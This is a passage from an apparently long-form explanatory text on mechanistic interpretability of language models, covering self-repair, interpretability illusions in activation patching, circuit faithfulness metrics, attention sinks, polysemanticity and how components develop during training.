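Later parts of a language model can nevertheless compensate immediately, as the Backup Name Movers did. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how common this is on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and compared the change in the logit with the change in the head's direct effect:

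$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, which means later parts of the network have made up for more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, especially for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the rest of the network overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

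They admit that at first they "assumed that models were intentionally self-repairing". That is an adaptive story, and part of the explanation turned out to be arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its size. Removing a head that agrees with the other components usually makes the stream smaller, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller too and everything that remains counts for more:

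$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. The 2% change in scale has made up for 0.19 of the 0.5 lost, although no component exists for that purpose. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as rough.

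Removing a head can also have less effect than the head's own contribution because other components normally work against it. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found this in the indirect-object circuit. After ablation of the three Name Movers, the two Negative Name Movers accounted for 39% of the self-repair because they had less copying to suppress. The Backup heads instead compensated by attending more to the recipient's name.

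Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a researcher will still notice them after partial repair. That is reasonable for the strongest heads, but researchers could easily misclassify borderline ones. The argument also leaves open how to describe a head with a large direct effect whose removal changes nothing. Such a head contributes to the answer in the ordinary run, but the network can do without it, so researchers should report both its direct effect and the effect of removing it.

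### A direction that seems to carry the signal

Researchers often patch only part of a component's activity, along a direction that may represent one piece of information. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can have the expected effect even if the network doesn't use that direction. They call this an interpretability illusion.

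Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It computes three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, from an input $x$ and outputs $0h_1 + 2h_2 + 1h_3 = x$. Only the third value passes $x$ to the output. The first is *disconnected*, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

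Now take the direction $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\ 1/\sqrt{2},\ 0)$, which combines the disconnected and dormant values and leaves out the one that carries the signal. Patching along $v$ means measuring how far each run's hidden values extend in that direction (call this $p$) and adding the difference:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{base}})\,v$$

1. Run the network on the base input, 1, to get $h = (1, 0, 1)$, and on the source input, 5, to get $h = (5, 0, 5)$.
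2. The values of $p$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$, so the difference is $4/\sqrt{2}$. All of it comes from the disconnected value.
3. Adding $4/\sqrt{2}$ times $v$ adds 2 to each of the first two values and gives $(3, 2, 1)$.
4. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly as if the researcher had changed the input to 5.

Patching either of the first two values alone would have left the output at 1. The combined patch switches on the dormant value based on a difference in the disconnected one, which opens a pathway that is never active without patching.

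This can happen in real networks. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activity are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues studied the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that seemed to carry the signal for the position of the names. They scored each patch by the percentage it removed from the logit difference, so a score above 100% meant that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

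| What they patched | Whole activity | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model give the right answer, but patching one direction in it cut the model's preference for that answer by almost half. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues present it as a genuine representation of position.

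### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped invent distributed alignment search, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues' test would also reject good explanations. (The Wu of the group-multiplication study is someone else.) In the toy network, the direction that carries the signal is $(0, 0, 1)$. The output depends on $2h_2 + h_3$, so the part of this direction that can affect the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

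The figure of 1.8 comes from using the shortened vector without rescaling it. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction requires, the output is 5 and the good direction passes. But the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling it gives 2.6, so neither version of the test identifies the right direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction between the two directions is artificial here, because redescribing the hidden values can swap them.

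The argument about GPT-2 is more important. Wu, Geiger and colleagues point out that the MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can drop by a large percentage when nothing interesting has happened. For example, lowering the probability of a name from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the logit difference by about half.

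GPT-2 differs from that example on this task. The model starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and removing 46.7% of the average logit difference would leave odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that several components often share a signal, so one that consistently provides half of it matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

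Wu, Geiger and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on recalled facts, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only force one particular answer. The objection is fair, and testing the direction on other facts would address it.

The two groups agree about most of the measurements. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search, they also found a strong position signal in the residual stream and almost none in the MLP. They disagree about what a successful patch in the MLP would mean. Makelov and colleagues think it would create a signal that the network doesn't use, while Wu, Geiger and colleagues would count it as a discovery about how the network distributes information. The MLP might also contain two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely,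 because the same pattern should then appear in any MLP between two parts that communicate.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, as a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activity add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect of the opposite sign. Learned directions often have larger effects than the whole activity that contains them, and researchers have read this as a sign that the direction isolates a concept cleanly. In the MLP above, effects of −8% for the whole and 46.7% for the part imply that the rest contributes about −55%.

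The usual training objective rewards directions that have large effects, so it tends to select parts of the state whose effects the other parts offset. In one small model judging film reviews, changing a learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as changing the whole review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of changing the whole input, and most of the excess disappeared. This held across 14 models.

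Their remedy is easy to apply, since it only requires patching the whole state at the same place and reporting that effect beside the learned direction's. By this standard even the residual-stream direction's effect is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole state, but that is no reason to doubt that the signal is there.

A comparison with a random direction can miss such problems. Eftekharizadeh's direction for the expert's cue clearly beat random directions of matching geometry, and only a comparison with a direction fitted to scrambled labels revealed the weakness. One other model passed this stricter control on one measure, but that result is hard to interpret because the real and scrambled interventions changed the model's activity by different amounts.

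### Locating a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly.

Researchers used causal tracing to locate a fact in the model. They added random noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which made the model lose the answer. Then they restored the original activity in a few layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. They edited facts with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

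Tracing did not predict where editing would work. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the maximum possible change on average, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But edits also scored above 96% at all the other layers tested except the last. If editing works at almost any layer, a successful edit isn't evidence that the researcher found where the model stores the fact.

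Hase and colleagues did find a relation when they made the editing task more like tracing, with edits meant to restore the true answer from a noisy input. Even then, choosing a good layer in advance worked better than choosing one from the tracing results. Tracing can still correctly locate the information in an ordinary run. Overwriting an answer is a different task, and Makelov and colleagues give one reason it can succeed at other layers, which is that an edit to a single layer can work through a dormant pathway whether or not that layer stores the fact.

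### What a faithfulness score depends on

The indirect-object circuit's score of 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then rescored the circuit using other reasonable methods.

- Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but ablated whole heads. Ablating the connections outside the circuit instead gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
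- Replacing outputs with those from another prompt, rather than with an average, lowered the score.
- Ablating at every token position, rather than leaving the circuit's own positions alone, lowered it too.
- Using more reference prompts to calculate the average raised the score.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%. The score also depended on whether the averaging was done before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives $2/2.5 = 80\%$. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives $(50\% + 200\%)/2 = 125\%$. Neither average shows that the circuit was far off on both prompts. On the real task, Miller and colleagues found a wide spread between individual prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A ratio can easily become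 that large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. One of their examples is a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about position. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection. Replacing the connection's output with its output on another prompt preserves the information, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Each circuit is correct for the type of ablation used to define it.

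A circuit tested with zero ablation has to include whatever makes GPT-2 expect a name at all, while one tested with mean ablation can leave that out. A score near 87% under one method is therefore a meaningful result for the question that method tests. If a small change in method turns the score into 120% or −10%, the researcher should at least say which question the explanation is meant to answer.

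### Testing six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced a single score with three statistical tests.

*Equivalence* asks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a random prompt:

$$\left|P(\text{circuit scores higher}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

*Independence* is the test of whether removing the circuit removes everything relevant to the task. If it does, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the original model's scores. *Minimality* is the test of whether every connection in the circuit is needed. The researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured how much difference removing a connection from those paths made. They then checked whether removing each of the circuit's own connections made more difference than most of those removals.

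The tests covered six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers, where the right circuit is known. The other four were circuits for continuing a repeated sequence (induction), completing Python documentation, choosing a later year, and identifying the indirect object in a sentence.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
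| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect-object and years circuits, which failed every test, were the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and documentation circuits came from much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the years circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

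A circuit can fail these tests without being seriously wrong. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass. The minimality test removes connections one at a time, which can make backups such as the Backup Name Movers look unnecessary.

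The indirect-object circuit was also significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size, but Shi and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison. When they patched in activity from corrupted prompts, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This effect disappeared with zero ablation, so it probably came from the choice of prompts.

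### From "it matters" to "it does this"

All these measurements concern whether a component or circuit matters, and how much. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend a different kind of experiment to find out what a component does. The researcher states the operation the component supposedly performs, then works out which quantities an intervention should change, where and when, and which should stay roughly the same.

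Wang and colleagues' copying test for head 9.9 was partly of this kind. The shared component G from the start of this section would fail such a test, because its output is the same whatever name is in the sentence. The account of head 9.9 also predicts that the head's output will hardly change if the sentence mentions a book instead of a drink.

Makelov and colleagues took a similar approach to the position signal. They calculated which direction in the residual stream would most shift the Name Movers' attention from one name to the other, rather than searching for any direction that changed the answer. If the explanation of the circuit is right, patching along that direction should reverse the model's preference. The patch removed 111.5% of the logit difference.

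*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also studied how the model writes rhymes. The researchers gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The model might have written the line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it might have chosen the rhyme first and written towards it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

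Finding features for "rabbit" active at the line break shows that the information was present, but not that the model used it. If those features hold a planned ending, suppressing them there should produce a line that ends in a different rhyming word, with earlier words that lead up to it. If they only make the word "rabbit" more likely, the earlier words should stay much the same.

When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a different line that ended sensibly in "habit". When they also injected a feature for "green", the model wrote a line leading up to "green", even though it doesn't rhyme. These features influenced the ending when the researchers intervened at the line break, but not when they intervened at later words in the line. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word about 70% of the time.

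Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence of what the model normally does than injecting "green". An injected feature might work through a pathway that is usually dormant, but "rabbit" was already active before the intervention, and removing it changed the plan. The restructured lines are also evidence that the intervention didn't simply damage the model, since a damaged model would be unlikely to write a coherent line with a new rhyme.

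The Anthropic researchers discuss substantial limits of the study. They traced the circuits in a substitute model that only approximates the original and omits part of its computation. Their method doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do. It gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among those successes. The rhyme experiments therefore show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan the end of a line and sometimes does, but not how often.

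## By-products of training and the history of a component

Suppressing "rabbit" showed what a feature does in the finished model, but not why training produced it. A component that affects the output may still be a leftover from early training or a side effect of something else.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, warned about components that are by-products of training in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). The title is her name for studying only the final state of a network and ignoring how it got there. She writes that Europeans once believed a bird with a cuckoo's egg in her nest welcomed the chance to be hospitable. The bird does feed the chick devotedly, but seeing that she has been duped requires asking how cuckoos came to lay eggs in other birds' nests.

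Saphra takes several possibilities from biology. A component may have lost its original use, like the human tailbone. It may have mattered only because something else needed it to develop, as a complex eye needs light-sensing cells first. Or it may be a side effect that never did anything. Language models plausibly contain leftovers, because early in training they rely on simple statistics about which words follow which, and later pick up longer patterns.

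In the 2025 Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra described neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. When researchers stopped such neurons from forming during training, performance improved, even though it seems natural that the network would need them. Saphra suggested that they may be vestigial. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because a network that has these neurons may still depend on them even if a network that never develops them can learn to manage without them.

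### Gradient descent and natural selection

Saphra says plainly that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, isn't literally evolution. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight $w$ would affect the loss $L$ on a batch of examples, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Like evolution, this process makes small changes to what is already there, and it can get stuck at a poor solution when every small change would make it worse.

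Gradient descent also differs from natural selection in ways that matter. Natural selection requires a population whose members vary and reproduce, whereas gradient descent adjusts one network. Mutations are random with respect to what an animal needs, but each step of gradient descent is calculated to reduce the network's error. Mayr noted that a harmful trait can spread along with a useful one. This is less likely to preserve a harmful part of a network, because gradient descent adjusts every weight separately.

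A harmless part can easily survive. If a weight stops affecting the loss, its gradient is zero and it stays where it is. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but this can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.0004 and a decay of 0.1, an unused weight keeps

$$(1 - 0.0004 \times 0.1)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.45$$

of its size after 20,000 steps.

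Whether a component can have a selected function depends on how strictly we define the term. Neander's definition mentions natural selection, so it excludes networks. Wright's requires only that an effect explain why the part is there. Engineers put an attention head in the network, but its weights have their present values because of how earlier changes affected the loss. If the loss repeatedly fell when the head copied names slightly more, then copying names helps to explain why the head is as it is. That seems close enough to selection for the term to be useful.

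It may still be hard to say which effect training favoured, because a batch contains many kinds of text. In the simplest form of gradient descent, though, each step is an average over the $n$ examples in the batch:

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial w}$$

A researcher who recorded every training step could therefore add up how much sentences about giving had changed the weights of head 9.9, and compare that with the changes from lists or repeated names. The comparison would be incomplete, because each change also depends on the state of the other heads at the time, but nobody can make a similar comparison for the evolution of a giraffe's neck.

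Networks have other advantages over fossils. Researchers can save checkpoints, and some open families of models, such as Pythia, come with them. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) call the study of networks through their training "developmental interpretability". Researchers can also train the same network again from a different random start. If a structure and an ability appear together across many such runs, with everything else held fixed, they are more likely to be linked than if they were seen together only once. Researchers can also change the training itself. The main obstacle is access. As Saphra told Quanta Magazine, companies rarely release checkpoints, and large models seldom have more than one run to study.

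### Attention sinks

Many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token of a text, even when that token only marks the beginning. Researchers call this an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. These made up 46% of the heads in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion.

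The researchers infer that sinks "must provide an important mechanism for processing the context" because sinks are widespread and nobody deliberately built them into the models. Gould and Lewontin objected to this kind of inference. A trait can be widespread without having a function; the red colour of blood is an example.

But Barbero and colleagues also proposed that sinks are useful because they limit how much attention layers blend information from different tokens. After many layers of blending, the tokens can become too alike to tell apart. The first token usually has very little to pass on, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the blend. If sinks exist for this reason, they should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama figures fit the prediction about size, but larger models might instead have stronger sinks because they have more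 specialised heads whose functions don't apply to most tokens. The test of text length is better, because the researchers trained the models themselves and gave each the same total amount of text. Models trained on stretches of 128 tokens had practically no sinks, and those trained on longer stretches had many.

A third test is harder to interpret. The researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, an open Google model, and found that the effect spread further through the model when they removed the marker at the start. But removing the marker may itself do damage. In one of their small models, trained with the marker always at the start, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

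The rival account traces sinks to softmax, the function that turns a head's scores $s_j$ into attention weights:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so the head must attend to something even when it has no useful information to add. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested the effect of this constraint by training small models with different attention functions. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention.

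| Attention function | Weights must add up to 1 | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether the weights must add up to 1, so comparing them shows the effect of that restriction. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to the unrestricted sigmoid cut the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10. So sinks come at least partly from the restriction, and a language model can do about as well without them.

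Sinks may still be useful in a model that has softmax. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) considers a task in which a model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. The first token can contribute zero because it has no content, but the ordinary tokens can't all do so, because the model needs their content at the trigger. The paper proves that a single softmax layer must therefore put nearly all its attention on the first token whenever it needs to output zero. It also proves that a form of attention whose weights needn't add up to 1 can do the task without a sink. For softmax models with several layers, it proves only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

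Real heads can behave similarly. One head in Gemma 7B responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the starting marker. A sink like this is both a consequence of softmax and useful to a model that has softmax, much as the pendentives of St Mark's followed from the arches and also held up the dome. It is still uncertain how much of the benefit comes from limiting the blending of tokens. Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models are not evidence against this benefit, because a sigmoid head can limit blending by switching itself off.

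Later work supports the idea that sinks let heads do nothing. *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, a 2026 paper, gave heads an extra "phantom" position to attend to, and the attention moved there from the first token. Adding this position lowered the loss, but by less in a model with 124 million parameters than in one with 10 million, perhaps because the larger model already gets much of the benefit from an ordinary sink.

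Results from small models can also be misleading. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate that lets attention heads output nothing cuts attention to the first token more than ninefold in a model with 15 billion parameters. In the paper's own small models, average attention to the first token fell only from 0.316 to 0.261, and the ungated runs alone ranged from 0.089 to 0.455. The small models hadn't learned to close the gate, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when heads can switch off.

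### Neurons that share jobs by accident

The usual explanation of why one neuron responds to several unrelated things is that the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a trade-off in which such a network has to give up some accuracy on one feature to represent another. On this reading, features share neurons because sharing lets the network represent more of them.

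Lecomte and colleagues propose a different origin for polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, though they don't claim it replaces the usual one. The weights are random before training, so some neuron will by chance respond to dogs slightly more than the others do. Training strengthens that response. If something also favours having few active neurons, such as noise in the neurons or a penalty on activity, this neuron may become the only one that represents dogs. If the same neuron also happened to be the best starting point for aeroplanes, it can end up representing both.

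This can happen when there is plenty of room. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any two features have a 1 in $m$ chance of starting on the same neuron, so the expected number of such pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that is about eight pairs, even though there are 16 neurons for every feature. Only some of these pairs will still share a neuron after training. Sharing a neuron would cause interference between features that often occur together, which would raise the loss, so accidental sharing should be most common among features that rarely do.

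*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a neuron's responses don't reveal which account of its origin is correct. To show that a layer holds more features than it has neurons, a researcher has to recover that many features from it. Widening the layer would also help distinguish the accounts. If lack of space were the only cause, sharing should disappear once there is a neuron for every feature, whereas accidental sharing should decline gradually, in proportion to $1/m$. Retraining from new random starts would also test the accidental account, which predicts that different features will share neurons each time. Neither pattern should be expected if neurons extend their existing uses to related ones, as Cammarata proposes.

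### An ability that fades

Language models can pick up a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that a model can lose this ability after acquiring it. Researchers had generally assumed that models keep it.

Researchers gave small transformers eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could copy the label from the prompt. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorise the labels. To see which strategy it was using, the researchers assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random in test prompts, which made memorised labels useless.

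Accuracy on these prompts rose and then declined, while the training loss continued to fall. Earlier researchers had used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. A researcher who studied only one checkpoint could have reached different conclusions about how the network does the task, depending on which checkpoint it was.

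The two strategies may compete for space in the residual stream, with memorising winning. Wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly, as expected if the strategies compete for space. When the researchers trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve, extra width consistently helped memorising but not in-context learning, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that width simply improves in-context learning. Weight decay on the MLPs or the image-processing layers, where memorised labels are likely to be stored, also slowed the loss of in-context learning, but weight decay on the attention layers did not.

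A later study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), found that the strategies help each other as well as compete. On that reading, in-context learning isn't merely an accident of early training that a better strategy removes. The study also made in-context learning last by including the exact image the network had to label among the prompt's examples.

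Singh and colleagues didn't test large language models. They suggest that ordinary text, with its many rare words, may delay the decline. Their result is a reason to examine several checkpoints, but it doesn't show that any particular head in a language model is a leftover.

### Changing what a network learns

Checkpoints show the order of events. To find out whether one development depends on another, researchers have to interfere with training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. (This Chen is not the one who searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits.)

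Some of BERT's heads attend from a word to the words it is grammatically linked to, for instance from "nests" to "builds" and "ugly" in a sentence about a bird building ugly nests. In ordinary training, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly, during a steep drop in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

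The attention pattern appears before the grammatical ability, which suggests that the pattern makes the ability possible. But across ordinary training runs from different random starts, models with more syntactic attention weren't better at language, which gave reason to doubt this. Chen and colleagues themselves mention that the pattern might turn out to be a by-product, like the chin, or a vestige, like the tailbone.

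They tested it by adding a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i, j)$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the ordinary loss, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three random starts after 100,000 steps. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar test.

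| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training made the model worse at grammar, and the sudden improvement never came. This is much better evidence than the order of events alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical abilities. That is a little strong, because the model still scores 67%, and they acknowledge that it eventually develops other ways to represent some of the necessary information. The penalty also makes it harder for the model to use certain informative words. Penalising attention to equally informative words that aren't grammatical neighbours would help show whether the grammatical relation is what matters.

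Encouraging the pattern didn't improve grammar and made the loss much worse. Perhaps a model needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention. If all the ordinary runs had enough, that would also explain why they showed no correlation.

Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The researchers think syntactic attention competes with another strategy, which appears at around 6,000 steps when they suppress syntactic attention. If they stopped suppressing it well after that point, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened. A component can therefore be useful in the finished network but interfere with learning early in training.

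Changing training answers a different question from ablating a finished network, and the two can disagree.

| Removing the part after training | Preventing it during training | A likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does harm | Does harm | The network uses the part and can't easily replace it |
| Does harm | Does no harm | The network uses the part but could have learned another way |
| Does no harm | Does harm | Something else needed the part in order to develop, or a backup now covers for it |
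| Does no harm | Does no harm | The part may be a by-product |

The neurons that respond only to cats could belong in either the second row or the last.

### The revised role of induction heads

Induction heads, which also appear in the indirect-object circuit, raise the logit of whatever token followed the current one earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues, set out to show that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. Part of its evidence was that the heads appeared in training just as in-context learning improved. A 2024 survey, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, still gave this timing as the reason for assuming that the heads were critical, although it also cited experiments that manipulated them.

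Other heads turned out to matter too. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose output seems to represent the task itself, such as giving the capital of a country. To score a head, researchers average its output over prompts for one task and copy the average into a prompt with scrambled examples. The head scores high if this makes the model more likely to give the right answer. Some high-scoring heads didn't behave as induction heads on random repeated text.

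Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Ablating either kind reduced accuracy on tasks learned from ten examples. But the function-vector heads also tended to have high induction scores, so some of the harm from ablating induction heads might have come from heads that did both jobs. When they spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads did about as little harm as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of harm.

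Olsson and colleagues had also defined in-context learning differently, as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, though the gap narrowed as model size increased. The older finding was therefore partly right about what it measured, but it was a mistake to extend it to learning a task from a few examples.

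Yin and Steinhardt then looked at eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had earlier scored highly as induction heads, and the researchers saw no heads change in the other direction. Accuracy on the example-based tasks began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did, so induction heads may have mattered more for these tasks early in training than they do in the finished model.

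Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. Induction heads may be a stepping stone from which the more effective function-vector heads develop. Alternatively, the heads that seem to change may do both jobs throughout, with their induction scores falling as their attention becomes more varied. The first explanation doesn't account for why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The second doesn't easily account for why ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much harm. They prefer the first but call it a conjecture, and they leave it to future work to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

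### When history matters

That test is necessary because almost everything a network does well improves during training. Two abilities can improve together without either depending on the other, and one part can appear before another just because it is easier to learn. Eight checkpoints may also leave out much of what happened between them. Saphra likewise writes in The Gradient that causal claims need interventions.

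She also accepts that some claims don't need historical evidence. People knew that eyes see long before anyone knew how eyes evolved. Similarly, a researcher can establish that a neuron responds to some property of the text, or that head 9.9 copies the name it attends to, by studying the finished network. Learning how the head developed might lead to a better description of what it does, but it couldn't overturn a well-run test of its current behavior.

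Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout may explain why the Backup Name Movers exist. If so, networks trained without dropout should have fewer of them or none. To test this, someone could train several copies of GPT-2 small with dropout and several without, then ablate the Name Movers in each.

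## Whether an explanation holds on new inputs and in other models

Wang and colleagues studied the indirect-object circuit in a single trained network, GPT-2 small, using sentences built from 15 templates. They chose the heads, named them and settled on an algorithm while looking at those sentences, so it isn't surprising that the explanation fits them. Sentences they didn't use for those choices are a better test, because nobody could have adjusted the explanation to fit them. Retraining GPT-2 small would also help to show whether the circuit is peculiar to one network.

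### A neuron with three meanings

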